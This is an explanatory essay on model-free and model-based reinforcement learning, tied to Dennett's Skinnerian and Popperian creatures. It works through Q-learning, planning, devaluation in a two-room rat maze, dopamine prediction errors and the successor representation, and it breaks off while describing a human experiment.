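# Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning: from trial and error to foresight

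## Learning from reward and Dennett's kinds of creature

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses a numerical signal, the reward, to learn which actions to take as it interacts with its surroundings. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Nobody shows it the right action, so it tries actions and adjusts according to whether reward follows. The methods fall into two families. Model-free methods build up a record of how much reward actions have brought. Model-based methods use a model, meaning anything that lets the agent predict the next situation and the reward that would follow an action, and choose actions using those predictions. Two rats may look identical as they turn left in a maze, though one turns because doing so has brought reward before and the other because it is hungry and expects food there.

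The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made what seems to be the same distinction between kinds of creature. Some can find out whether an action is good only by performing it, while others can try it out internally first. Dennett and the engineers developed their distinctions separately, though both derive from the psychology of animal learning.

### The law of effect

That ancestor is the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike put forward at the start of the twentieth century. Under this law, an animal repeats the behaviours that succeed and abandons the ones that don't. Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that, on Thorndike's account, the animal learns a link between a stimulus and a response. The reward "stamps in" the link but isn't part of what the animal learns. A rat that has learned to press a lever this way has a strong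 tendency to press when it sees the lever, but it has not learned that pressing produces food.

Critics have long worried that the law of effect is circular. If a reward is defined as whatever strengthens the behaviour that came before it, then rewards strengthen behaviour by definition. Meehl (1950) took up this worry in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, starting from a review by the psychologist Leo Postman. Postman had pointed out that Thorndike's predecessors, Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain, openly appealed to pleasure and pain, whereas Thorndike's law was one of "effect, not affect" because he defined his satisfiers and annoyers without reference to feeling. Reinforcement learning also leaves feeling out of its definition of reward, which is just a number.

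In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975), Dennett asked what a psychological explanation of intelligent behaviour would have to look like. It cannot rely on something already intelligent, such as little men at the control panels of the nervous system, because their intelligence would also need explaining. The theory of natural selection already meets this standard, since it explains how blind variation and differential survival produce well-designed organisms without a designer. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) summarises Dennett's resulting thesis that all adaptive improvement ultimately depends on a process of generating candidates and testing them. The law of effect describes this process within an individual's lifetime.

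### The Tower of Generate and Test

Dennett later developed the idea into a scheme with several levels. He presented it in his lecture *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994) and at more length in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the version most people cite. He warned that the scheme was outrageously oversimplified but thought the simplification was worthwhile.

Darwinian creatures are on the ground floor. Mutation and recombination produce varied organisms, and those better suited to their environment leave more descendants. Individuals don't learn, so improvement happens only between generations.

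Some lineages then produced organisms whose behaviour could change during their lives in response to events. Dennett notes that such an organism needs built-in reinforcers to benefit from this flexibility, internal responses that happen to favour actions that are good for it. Without them, it would try out various behaviours but do no better than its hard-wired relatives. An organism with both flexibility and reinforcers is a Skinnerian creature, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who studied this kind of learning as operant conditioning. It tries one response after another until something reinforces one of them, and the next time it meets the same situation, it tries that response first. Skinner regarded conditioning as a continuation of natural selection, taking over where inherited behaviour stops.

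A creature that learns this way has to survive its early mistakes. Popperian creatures run less of this risk because they reject the worst options before acting. To do so, they need what Dennett calls an inner environment, an internal arrangement that tends to favour the same actions the outer world would have favoured. It must hold a good deal of information about the outer world, but it need not be a copy. Dennett makes fun of the idea of a little stove in the head hot enough to burn a little finger. He does demand an unmysterious account of how the information got in, how it stays there and how it comes to select actions. The inner environment makes a Popperian creature's first move better than chance in a situation where a merely Skinnerian creature would have to be lucky.

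(The tower goes on to Gregorian creatures, after the psychologist Richard Gregory, which improve their inner environments with tools that their culture hands them, above all words.)

The name "Popperian" comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, whom Dennett quotes as saying that this sort of design "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Popper wrote something very close to this in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968). He said that scientists try to eliminate their false theories, that "they try to let them die in their stead", and that the believer, "whether animal or man", perishes with his false beliefs. Popper was writing about criticism, which he thought becomes possible only once a language lets people set a theory down outside their own heads and argue about it. Dennett applied the phrase to animals too. He counts mammals, birds, reptiles and fish as Popperian,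 and suspects that any purely Skinnerian creatures will be found among simple invertebrates such as the sea slug *Aplysia*.

Animals don't sort neatly into the lower levels of Dennett's scheme either. Godfrey-Smith, working from a 2013 survey of learning in invertebrates, finds reports of trial-and-error learning in bees, crabs and crickets, but none in spiders, wasps or millipedes. He treats the gaps cautiously, since an experimenter may have used the wrong stimuli or never published a negative result. He also adds a kind of creature that Dennett left out, the "Humean" creature, which learns that one event predicts another without having to try anything, as Pavlov's dogs learned that the bell meant food. If the survey is taken at face value, every animal that learns by trial and error can also learn in this simpler way, and many animals can learn only in the simpler way.

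Godfrey-Smith also asks whether a creature stops being Skinnerian when it becomes Popperian. He reads Dennett as mostly treating the kinds as exclusive, though Dennett also calls Skinnerian creatures a subset of the Darwinian ones, which suggests nesting. The nested reading is more useful because people preview some of their actions and pick up others by unthinking repetition, so they don't fit a single exclusive kind. On this reading, the interesting contrast is between Popperian creatures and *merely* Skinnerian ones, which learn only by reinforcement.

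More than twenty years after the book, in *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), Dennett described all four kinds as "cartoons or caricatures" of real minds, and he now allowed for creatures in between. A rat that falls ill after eating something with a distinctive taste will avoid that taste after a single experience. This is much faster than blind trial and error, but Dennett thinks the rat relies on a simple association with smell and taste that an experimenter can easily trick. He credits the rat with a design improvement that has a Popperian rationale, but not with a comprehending model.

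### The problem an agent has to solve

Reinforcement learning supplies the definitions that Dennett's sketches of creatures lack. They begin with the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of the agent's situation. At each moment the environment is in some state *s*, and the agent chooses an action *a*. The agent then receives a reward, whose average is R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), the transition probability. The process is called "Markov", after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Anything earlier in the history that matters has to be included in the description of the state.

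Haas's *Reinforcement learning* describes the environment as whatever the agent interacts with and cannot change at will, which often includes parts of the agent's own body. The agent may observe only part of its environment and may not know at first how it works. In a machine, the researcher specifies the reward to define what the system should achieve. In an animal, the nervous system has to assign rewards to tastes, warmth and other sensations, and how it does this is still disputed.

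The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less than earlier ones. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward one step away counts at γ times its size, a reward two steps away at γ² times, and so on. The total that results is the return. (The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), goes further and proposes that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing expected cumulative reward; the proposal goes by the name of the reward hypothesis and is contested.)

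A policy, π, is the agent's rule for acting, where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in *s* and follows the policy. The value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes *a* in *s* and follows the policy from then on.

Reward differs from value, though people new to the subject often confuse them. Haas illustrates the difference with the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans is not, so an agent that considered only reward would never do it, but grinding has a high value because it leads to drinking the coffee.

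The equation that ties these quantities together carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. For a given policy it reads:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × ( R(s, a) + γ × Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) )

The value of a state is the expected reward on the agent's next step plus the expected discounted value of the state that follows. The first sum averages over the actions the policy might choose, and the second averages over the states that might follow. The expression in the large brackets is the action value, Q(s, a).

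Suppose drinking the coffee brings a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and no other step brings a reward. The policy always goes on to the next step, and γ is 0.9. A ready cup then has a value of 10. Ground beans, one step earlier, have a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and whole beans have a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the grinder jams one time in ten and ends the attempt with no coffee, the value of whole beans falls to 0.9 × (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0) = 7.29. The reward for drinking the coffee is still 10, but the lower transition probability from whole beans to ground beans reduces the value of whole beans.

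For the best possible policy the average over actions gives way to a maximum, since the best policy takes the best action available:

V(s) = maxₐ ( R(s, a) + γ × Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) )

An agent that knew these optimal values and which action attained the maximum in each state would have nothing left to learn. The equation states a condition that the values must meet but doesn't specify how to find them, and model-free and model-based methods differ in how they do this.

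### With a model and without one

The right-hand side of Bellman's equation contains P, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and R, the rewards. A model-based agent has P and R, or estimates of them, and uses them to compute the consequences of its actions, which is called planning. The agent may be given its model, as a chess program is given the rules of chess, or may learn it by keeping track of which states followed which.

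A model-free agent does not use P or R. It acts, observes the reward and the next state, and raises or lowers its stored estimate for that action depending on whether the result was better or worse than expected. Likely transitions occur more often in the agent's experience, so its estimates average over outcomes without the calculation a model-based agent would do. (Some model-free methods adjust the policy directly and do not need to store action values.) Drummond and Niv describe the stored number as a cached summary of past experience. It estimates the total reward that follows an action, with no breakdown of where the reward comes from, so if one component changes, the agent cannot find and correct that component in the total.

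The word "model" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In most current writing about artificial intelligence, a model is a trained neural network, as in "language model". In reinforcement learning, a model is anything that predicts the next state and the reward, such as a table of counts, a set of physical equations, the rules of a board game or a neural network. A neural network can also hold cached values instead of making these predictions, so an agent that consists of a very large neural network can still be model-free.

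Model-free methods can still use representations. Haas notes that deep reinforcement learning, which combines these methods with neural networks, relies on representations that the network learns. An agent that plays a video game from the raw screen may come to represent walls, enemies and its own position in order to estimate the value of each button press. It is model-free because it does not get its values or its policy by predicting what would happen next, but it may also have learned other things about the world.

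Two of Dennett's creatures seem to match the two kinds of reinforcement learning closely. A Skinnerian creature tries actions and keeps the ones that reinforcement favours, which nearly describes model-free learning. A Popperian creature first tests its actions in an inner environment full of information about the outer one, which sounds like planning with a model. A blog post on the tower, *Tower of optimisation* (2011), has Skinnerian creatures learning by simple reinforcement learning and gives Popperian creatures a world model in which to test their actions. Neuroscientists have drawn a similar comparison, which Drummond and Niv trace to Nathaniel Daw and colleagues. In that comparison, model-free learning formalizes Thorndike's idea of stamped-in responses, while model-based learning formalizes the view of his opponent Edward Tolman that animals learn maps of what leads to what.

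The mapping is a hypothesis, though, and it can hold at most for creatures that learn from reward, which is a separate ability from previewing one's actions. *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), by the roboticist Alan Winfield, describes a small robot linked to a simulation of itself and its surroundings. Every half-second the simulator tested about 30 possible next actions, looking about 70 centimetres ahead for each, and blocked the ones with bad consequences. Winfield called the robot an artificial Popperian creature, and by Dennett's description it seems to be one. But Winfield mentions no learning from reward. The engineers supplied the simulator and decided which consequences counted as bad.

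The division between model-free and model-based agents may not always match Dennett's division between Skinnerian creatures, which learn by trying actions, and Popperian creatures, which first test actions internally. An agent might use a model only when idle, to improve its stored values, and then act on those values without looking ahead. An agent that was given no model might also start to look ahead after enough training. How to classify such agents depends partly on what has to happen inside a creature before it counts as having tested an action, and philosophers disagree about that.

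## Cached values and planning compared on one example

A maze with two rooms can show how model-free and model-based methods work and where they differ. A hungry rat starts at a junction and can turn left into room 1, where its only option is to eat cheese, or right into room 2, where its only option is to eat carrots. The cheese is worth 4 to the rat and the carrots are worth 3. Turning brings no reward, and the trip ends once the rat has eaten. There is no discounting (γ = 1), so the true value of turning left is 4 and that of turning right is 3. The rat has to learn these values, which is difficult because it must choose one step before it reaches any food.

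### Learning the maze by trial and error

One standard model-free method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, set out the method and proved that it finds the best policy under certain conditions. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every action in every state. Each time it acts, it changes the entry for the action it has just taken:

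Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the state it just reached, and a′ ranges over the actions available there. The expression in the large brackets is the prediction error, which is the agent's new estimate (the reward plus the best value in its table for the new state) minus the old table entry. A positive error means that things are going better than that entry predicted. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent adds to the old entry. With α at 0.5, the entry moves halfway to the new estimate.

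This is very close to Bellman's equation for the best policy, except that it uses one actual reward and one actual next state instead of the averages over R and P, so the agent doesn't need a model.

All the entries start at 0. On its first trip the rat turns left. It gets no reward for turning, and the entry for taking the cheese is still 0, so the error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 and "left" stays at 0. Then it takes the cheese. Nothing follows the meal, so the error is 4 − 0 = 4, and "take cheese" goes up to 2. The entry for "left" is still 0, even though turning left led the rat to the cheese.

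On the second trip, turning left leads to a room whose best entry is 2. The error is 0 + 2 − 0 = 2, so "left" rises to 1. The error for taking the cheese is 4 − 2 = 2, so "take cheese" rises to 3. On the third trip, the error for turning left is 0 + 3 − 1 = 2, so "left" rises to 2, and the error for taking the cheese is 4 − 3 = 1, so "take cheese" rises to 3.5. Over the three trips, "left" has gone 0, 1, 2 while "take cheese" has gone 2, 3, 3.5. Both will approach 4, but "left" lags behind because each trip can only pass back what earlier trips put into the entry for room 1. The lag grows with distance, so if the rat had to perform ten actions to reach the cheese, the entry for the first would not change until the tenth trip.

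A rat that always chose the action with the highest entry would always turn left after its second trip. That does no harm here, because left is the better choice. But if the rat had turned right on its first two trips, "right" would be at 0.75 and "left" at 0, and it would keep turning right and eating carrots. The agent therefore has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action with a lower entry.

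Watkins and Dayan include this requirement in their theorem. The table converges on the optimal values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. The rewards must also stay within a fixed limit, and the learning rates for each action must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A rate of 1/n on the nth try satisfies both conditions. A constant rate of 0.5 fails the second, but this doesn't matter in this maze because the cheese is always there. If the cheese were missing on one trip in ten, the value of "take cheese" would never settle, because a single empty plate would halve it.

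### Looking ahead in a model of the maze

A planner needs a model of the maze instead of a table of values. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, divide this model into three parts: transitions, outcomes and utilities. The transitions are left to room 1 and right to room 2. The outcomes are cheese in room 1 and carrots in room 2. The utilities are how much the rat currently wants each food, 4 for cheese and 3 for carrots.

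The simplest way to use the model is exhaustive look-ahead. Starting from the present state, the planner works out where each action would lead, then where each action available there would lead, and so on until every path has ended. It adds up the rewards along each path and gives each action the total of the best path that begins with it. From the junction, left leads to room 1 and then to cheese, for a total of 0 + 4 = 4. Right leads to room 2 and then to carrots, for a total of 0 + 3 = 3, so the rat turns left. If an action could lead to more than one state, the planner weights the totals by their probabilities, as with the jamming coffee grinder.

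The model is also quick to learn. After one trip each way, it is complete, and the planner can compute the correct values of 4 and 3. The Q-learner still has both turns at 0 after the same two trips. Daw explains in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* that model-free methods take on a hard learning problem to make choosing simple. A planner's learning is straightforward because it only records immediate rewards and single steps, but it has to do most of its work when it chooses.

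### When the cheese loses its worth

Once both rats have made enough trips, the Q-learner's table has "left" and "take cheese" at 4, and "right" and "take carrots" at 3. The planner computes the same numbers each time it reaches the junction. Except when exploring, both rats turn left on every trip, so an observer could not tell which was which.

Now the experimenter takes the rats out of the maze and makes cheese worthless to them, perhaps by letting them eat it until they want no more or by pairing it with illness. (Psychologists do this with real animals to find out what controls their behaviour.) Then the experimenter returns the rats to the junction.

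The only change in the planner's model is the utility of cheese, which is now 0. Looking ahead gives 0 + 0 = 0 for left and 0 + 3 = 3 for right, so the rat turns right on its first trip.

The Q-learner's table has not changed, because none of its entries is for cheese itself. The "take cheese" entry is for an action in room 1, which the rat has not visited since the cheese lost its value. "Left" is still at 4 and "right" is at 3, so the rat turns left.

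| Bad trip | Error on turning left | "Left" becomes | Error on taking the cheese | "Take cheese" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 + 2 − 4 = −2 | 3 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 + 1 − 3 = −2 | 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.5 |

The first bad trip doesn't lower the cached value of "left". After the second, "left" and "right" are tied at 3, and the rat may go either way. If it goes left a third time, "left" drops to 2, and the rat turns right from then on.

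A cached value records how much reward to expect in total, but not which rewards make up that total. The 4 in the table would be the same if the left-hand room had held a drink worth 4, so the rat has no reason to change it when the cheese becomes worth more or less.

Suppose the experimenter repeatedly put the Q-learner straight into room 1 to taste the worthless cheese, until the value of "take cheese" fell to 0. The value of "left" would still be 4, because the Q-learner had not made that turn again. It would need one more bad trip from the junction to lower that value to 2. Daw, Niv and Dayan simulated two learners that differ in the same way in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. Both can learn by experience that an outcome has lost its worth, but only the one that looks ahead uses this knowledge in choices earlier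 in the sequence.

Ordinary changes in hunger and thirst raise the same problem. Niv, Joel and Dayan, in *A normative perspective on motivation*, treat a motivational state as a mapping from outcomes to utilities, so a hungry animal and a full one value the same food differently. They suggest that habits can direct behaviour properly only in the motivational states that held during training. The Q-learner's table is correct for a rat as hungry as this one was when it learned the maze.

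A model alone is not enough to avoid the mistake. Reinforcement learning usually merges outcomes and utilities into a single reward function, as Daw and colleagues point out, and a planner built that way would store "taking what is in room 1 brings 4". Making cheese worthless somewhere else wouldn't change this entry, so the planner would also turn left. It would recover sooner than the Q-learner, because a single visit could correct the reward used in every later calculation. To turn right on the first trip, its model must include the fact that the food in room 1 *is cheese*.

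How many bad trips the Q-learner makes depends on its learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, two or three are enough to change its choice. With the shrinking rate of 1/n, which satisfies the convergence theorem, a rat that had already made a hundred trips to the cheese would need about 160 bad ones before "left" fell below 3. The theorem assumes that the world stays the same, and learning rates that satisfy it make the learner very slow to adapt when the world changes.

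An improvement can be harder for the Q-learner to detect than a loss. Suppose that, away from the maze, the carrots become worth 10 while the cheese stays at 4. The planner turns right immediately. The Q-learner still values "right" at 3, so it keeps turning left, and because the cheese is still worth 4, no prediction error corrects it. It can discover the improvement only by exploring. "Right" stays at 3 after one exploratory trip, then rises to 4.75 after the next and overtakes "left".

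### Computation, experience and error

Planning looks better on every count in this very small maze, but in a larger one the planner has many more paths to follow. The Q-learner compares two numbers at the junction, and would still compare only two if the maze had a thousand rooms behind each door. For the planner, ten junctions in a row with two turns at each give 1,024 paths, and twenty give over a million. If each turn could also lead to either of two places, twenty junctions would give about a trillion.

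In a Markov decision process, what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so a planner can work out one value per state instead of following every path separately. It sweeps through all the states repeatedly, applying Bellman's equation to each. In the two-room maze, the first sweep gives room 1 a value of 4 and room 2 a value of 3, and the next gives the junction a value of 4. According to Daw, the time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of states and the depth of the search. But the method has to handle all the states at once, and chess has far too many positions for that.

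A planner with a big problem therefore has to simplify its search. It can prune, following only some of the paths, at the risk of missing a prize or a trap on the others. Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use, prunes by sampling. Or the planner can stop looking after a few steps and use a cached value for whatever lies beyond. Daw and colleagues trace both ideas to the early work of Arthur Samuel, who wrote a program that learned to play checkers.

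Stopping the search early brings back the mistake that planning was supposed to prevent. A rat that looks only one step ahead predicts that left leads to room 1, then reads off room 1's stored value, which is 4. It turns left for cheese it doesn't want, even though it used a model to choose. Daw points out that, in general, choices stay insensitive to changes in any outcome in the unexplored part of the tree.

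Planning takes more computation but needs less experience. Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that had to press a lever and then go to a food tray, and they tracked the uncertainty in each method's estimates of the value of each action. Both methods started with the same uncertainty, but in every simulation the planner's estimates were more certain early in training, because each new observation immediately affected every value that depended on it. With cached values, the effect of an observation spreads back one step at a time, as it did from the cheese to the junction. This difference matters more when each trip is slow or dangerous. A program playing a computer game can make millions of trips, but a rat that needs a hundred visits to learn which path has the hawk over it will be killed before it can use that knowledge.

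The two methods also go wrong in different ways. Cached values can be out of date, while a planner can have a bad model. Watkins and Dayan warn that it "costs dearly" in the early stages of learning to calculate as if the current model were accurate. Imagine that the cheese is there on nine trips out of ten, and that the planner's first visit to room 1 falls on the tenth. Its model now has an empty room on the left. It computes 0 for left and 3 for right, turns right, and keeps turning right, though left is really worth 3.6 on average. More careful calculation won't help, because the calculation was correct. The rat has to explore, or at least keep a record of how little evidence its model rests on. (An unlucky start can mislead the Q-learner too, and it also has to explore.)

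Errors in a model can also build up over a long search. If each predicted step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a chain of twenty steps is right only about 36 per cent of the time. In their simulations, Daw and colleagues make the related assumption that each step of search adds some inaccuracy because the planner has to take shortcuts. Reading a cached value involves no search, so it adds almost no inaccuracy.

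Watkins and Dayan describe a continuum between Q-learning and planning, so the contrast is less sharp than the example of two separate rats makes it look. An agent that remembers its trips can apply the Q-learning update to the same trip many times. Replaying a single trip to the cheese three times would give the table the same values as three real trips did. If the agent replays all its old trips endlessly, it ends up with the values that a planner would compute from the same observations. Dyna, a family of algorithms, does something similar with steps simulated by a learned model. Replay reduces the number of real trips needed, but it doesn't solve the problem of the worthless cheese, because the remembered reward is still 4 and replaying it would keep the table at 4.

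### Dopamine and the prediction error

The prediction error began as a quantity in an algorithm, and neuroscientists later found activity that resembles it in dopamine neurons in the midbrain. These neurons respond to rewards with brief bursts. Once an animal has learned that a signal predicts the reward, the burst comes at the signal instead. Daw and colleagues treat this shift as a hallmark of learning with cached values.

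The shift also appears in the maze. Over the Q-learner's first four trips, the error on taking the cheese is 4, 2, 1, then 0.5, while the error on turning left is 0, 2, 2, then 1.5. The error at the cheese starts to shrink while the error at the turn is still growing. Eventually both fade, and only finding itself at the junction could still surprise the rat. The usual explanation is that the brain uses temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, in which each prediction helps to correct the one before it. On this account, dopamine changes connections in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions, and so strengthens actions that turned out better than predicted.

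The resemblance is close enough that neuroscientists use these algorithms to analyse recordings trial by trial, but it covers only part of what dopamine does. Niv (2007) links the slower-changing background level of dopamine to the rate at which the animal expects reward. That rate determines how much the animal loses by wasting time, and therefore how fast it should respond. Dayan, in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, argues from experiments on animal motivation that predicted future reward does not fully explain what motivates an animal. Daw says that the temporal-difference theories are so precise that experiments have repeatedly falsified them, but he thinks they are probably right within a limited scope. Dopamine neurons send signals to many parts of the brain, and the theories deal mainly with two targets, both in the striatum.

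A planner could also compute a value by looking ahead and use it in the same error formula to correct its stored values, so a prediction error doesn't prove that the values behind it are cached. Daw sees some support for this possibility in work he and his colleagues published in 2011 on human choices and prediction errors in the striatum. In the maze, the difference would appear on the first trip after the cheese loses its worth. If the prediction errors come from cached values alone, turning left produces an error of 0, and the rat registers the loss only when it takes the cheese. If the value of room 1 comes from looking ahead, the error is 0 + 0 − 4 = −4 as soon as the rat has turned left.

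## What counts as testing an action in an inner model

Dennett's Popperian creatures try actions out internally before they perform any, but he was not consistent about how much has to happen inside them. Under Godfrey-Smith's strict definition, the creature must be able to test actions offline, by working out what would happen if it did them, and choose the most effective one on that basis. So before it moves, it has to come up with candidate actions, predict each one's results and assess them.

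### Why a filter is not enough

Dennett sometimes sets a much lower standard, on which a creature is Popperian as long as it uses information from the environment to filter which new behaviours it tries. This is why fish qualify. Godfrey-Smith thinks Dennett mishandles his own hierarchy here, because classical conditioning, the kind of learning that Pavlov's dogs showed, already meets this standard.

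That kind of learning needs very little machinery. Suppose one neuron in a dog detects food and makes a second neuron fire, which triggers salivation. A third neuron detects a bell and also connects to the second, but too weakly to make it fire. If the bell and the food keep arriving together, the weak connection strengthens until the bell alone triggers salivation. What the dog has learned about its environment now shapes its behaviour, but the circuit does not register whether salivating did any good, so an animal that could not tell good outcomes from bad ones could still learn this way.

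Dennett's other description, that a Popperian creature's first move is better than chance, is also too broad. An inborn reflex to freeze under a hawk's shadow beats chance too, but natural selection produced it without the animal testing the action in an inner model.

Godfrey-Smith therefore requires an internal assessor of consequences. At the Popperian level of the tower, the test is supposed to happen inside the creature, and a filter that ignores consequences isn't a test of that kind. Far fewer animals count as Popperian under this stricter requirement. Humans do, and some mammals and birds may, but Godfrey-Smith doesn't think it is completely clear that any nonhuman animal does.

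### Expecting an event and previewing an action

Testing an action in an inner model takes more than accurate predictions, even predictions about the animal's own behaviour. A merely Humean creature learns only that one event predicts another. If it knocks a lever by accident and food arrives, it can learn that lever presses come before food, and it will expect food the next time the lever goes down. But as Godfrey-Smith points out, this knowledge cannot lead it to press the lever.

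His "Pearlian" creatures, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, reason about causes and can act on what they observe. Suppose the wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. A Humean creature may come to expect fruit on windy days, and a Skinnerian one may shake a branch by chance and repeat the action if fruit falls. A Pearlian creature sees what the wind did and realises that it could shake the branch itself. In 2014, the psychologist Alex Taylor and his colleagues set up a similar situation with a puzzle box. Two-year-old children worked out the new action from what they had seen, but New Caledonian crows did not.

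An animal can preview some actions without causal reasoning. The planning rat in the two-room maze learned where a left turn leads by turning left, so its model covers the effects of its own turns. It would need causal reasoning to preview an action it had never performed, whose effect it had only seen something else bring about. Godfrey-Smith suspects that fully internal testing may depend on causal reasoning, but leaves open whether a creature could have either ability without the other.

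### What makes something a model

One view is that a model resembles its target in structure. A street map is a model of a city because the marks on the paper stand in the same spatial relations as the streets. Godfrey-Smith's "Tolmanian" creatures carry maps of their surroundings. Evidence for such maps includes animals that take shortcuts and honeybees that get home after disruptions that would defeat simpler methods of navigation.

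On the other view, a model is defined by its content, information about what follows what. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues for this view using a simple model-based algorithm. The two-room maze shows why such algorithms support it. The planner's model could consist of separate notes, such as "left at the junction leads to room 1" and "room 1 contains cheese". The notes could be stored in any order and need not be arranged like the maze, but the planner could still look them up one by one and compute the value of each turn.

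Content separates planners from cached values better than resemblance does. The notes could be said to match the maze in an abstract way, since each note corresponds to one link in it, but resemblance that loose also occurs where there is no model. In the coffee example, the cached values of whole beans, ground beans and a ready cup were 8.1, 9 and 10, so they rise in the same order as the steps. An agent that stored only those numbers could not use them to find out what grinding leads to. A street map still counts as a model for anyone who can use it to work out where a left turn leads.

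### Latent learning

Tolman based much of his case for "cognitive maps" on latent learning, learning that doesn't show in behaviour until there is a reason to use it. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes the classic experiments by Blodgett and Tolman. Rats explored a maze of T-shaped junctions with no food in it and kept entering dead ends with no apparent improvement. After 3 to 11 days, the experimenters put food in the goal box. These rats then had a significant advantage over rats that had found food there from the start but had not explored the maze beforehand.

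A Q-learner could not have done this. If its table entries start at 0 and it never finds a reward, its prediction errors are all 0, so its table does not change during a week in the maze.

Karn and Munn tested whether rats that had explored a maze learned it faster merely because they had got used to being handled and confined. They gave other rats time to get used to confinement without exploring the maze. The explorers still learned faster than these rats, and the fastest learners were those whose exploration had always ended where food would later appear.

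These results are good evidence that rats learn a maze's layout without reward, but weaker evidence that a rat at a junction imagines where each turn leads before choosing, because it could instead have stored a forecast of where each turn usually leads. Menezes and colleagues simulated agents that store such forecasts. After 50 unrewarded trials, the agents learned to reach a reward faster than agents without that experience, and exploration that ended at the future reward site helped most, as it did for the rats.

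### A store of remembered trips

Many learning programs keep a buffer of past steps that records the state, action, reward and next state for each one. The buffer's content looks like a model, because an agent at the junction could look up what followed its earlier left turns, and then what followed its earlier visits to room 1, even if the records came from different trips.

Whether the agent tests actions depends on how it uses the buffer. If it chains memories together to compare left with right, it is using them as a model. If it only replays old steps to update its Q-learning table, it still chooses by cached values. The same records can serve as a model in one agent and as training material in another, so a definition of foresight has to mention use as well as content. (An agent can also do the chaining in idle moments before it reaches the junction.)

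### The successor representation

The stored forecasts in the latent-learning simulations are an example of the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) distinguish predictive representations like this one from predictive models. Given enough time, an agent can answer almost any question about the future by running a predictive model forward step by step. A predictive representation stores the answers to certain questions in advance, so it is quicker to use but less flexible.

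For every pair of states, the successor representation stores how often the agent can expect to visit the second after starting from the first, with later visits counting for less:

M(s, s′) = P(in s′ after 1 step) + γ × P(in s′ after 2 steps) + γ² × P(in s′ after 3 steps) + …

These probabilities assume that the agent keeps to its present policy. It learns the entries through prediction errors, much as it would learn cached values, but it predicts visits instead of reward. It stores the reward for arriving in each state, R(s′), separately. The value of a state is then a single sum:

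V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

To choose between actions, the agent keeps a separate row for each action and does the same sum. In the two-room maze, with eating each food treated as a state and γ = 1, a trained rat would store these numbers:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Cheese | Carrots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for arriving | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Expected visits after turning left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
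| Expected visits after turning right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Turning left is worth 1 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4, and turning right is worth 3. If the reward for cheese drops to 0, turning left is worth 0, and the rat turns right on its first trip afterward, as the planner did.

Now suppose that cheese keeps its value, but the experimenter swaps the two foods and then puts the rat directly into each room so that it discovers the swap. The rat updates its forecasts for the rooms, so it expects carrots in room 1. Its forecasts for the two turns don't change, because it has not made either turn since the swap. It still expects a left turn to lead to cheese, so it turns left and gets carrots. A planner would combine the old fact that left leads to room 1 with the new fact that room 1 holds carrots, and would turn right.

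The forecasts also depend on the rat's habits. If room 1 had always contained a bowl of oats that the rat ignored, the expected number of visits to the oats would be 0. If oats then became worth 10, they would add 10 × 0 = 0 to the sum, and the rat would miss the opportunity.

Even Tolman's maps may be forecasts of this kind. Rats have "place cells", neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. When a rat repeatedly runs along a track in one direction, the area where a cell fires spreads backwards, so the cell starts firing before the rat reaches the cell's original spot. Carvalho and colleagues explain that the successor representation produces the same shift, because earlier positions reliably lead to later ones.

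### Tests in people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people use stored forecasts. Participants learned two sequences of three states, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They then saw only the second half of each sequence, changed in one of two ways. In one condition, the rewards at the two ends were swapped. In the other, the rewards stayed in place but the middle states now led to the opposite ends. Participants then chose between the two starting states, which they had not revisited. In both conditions, the better choice was now the start that had originally led to $1.

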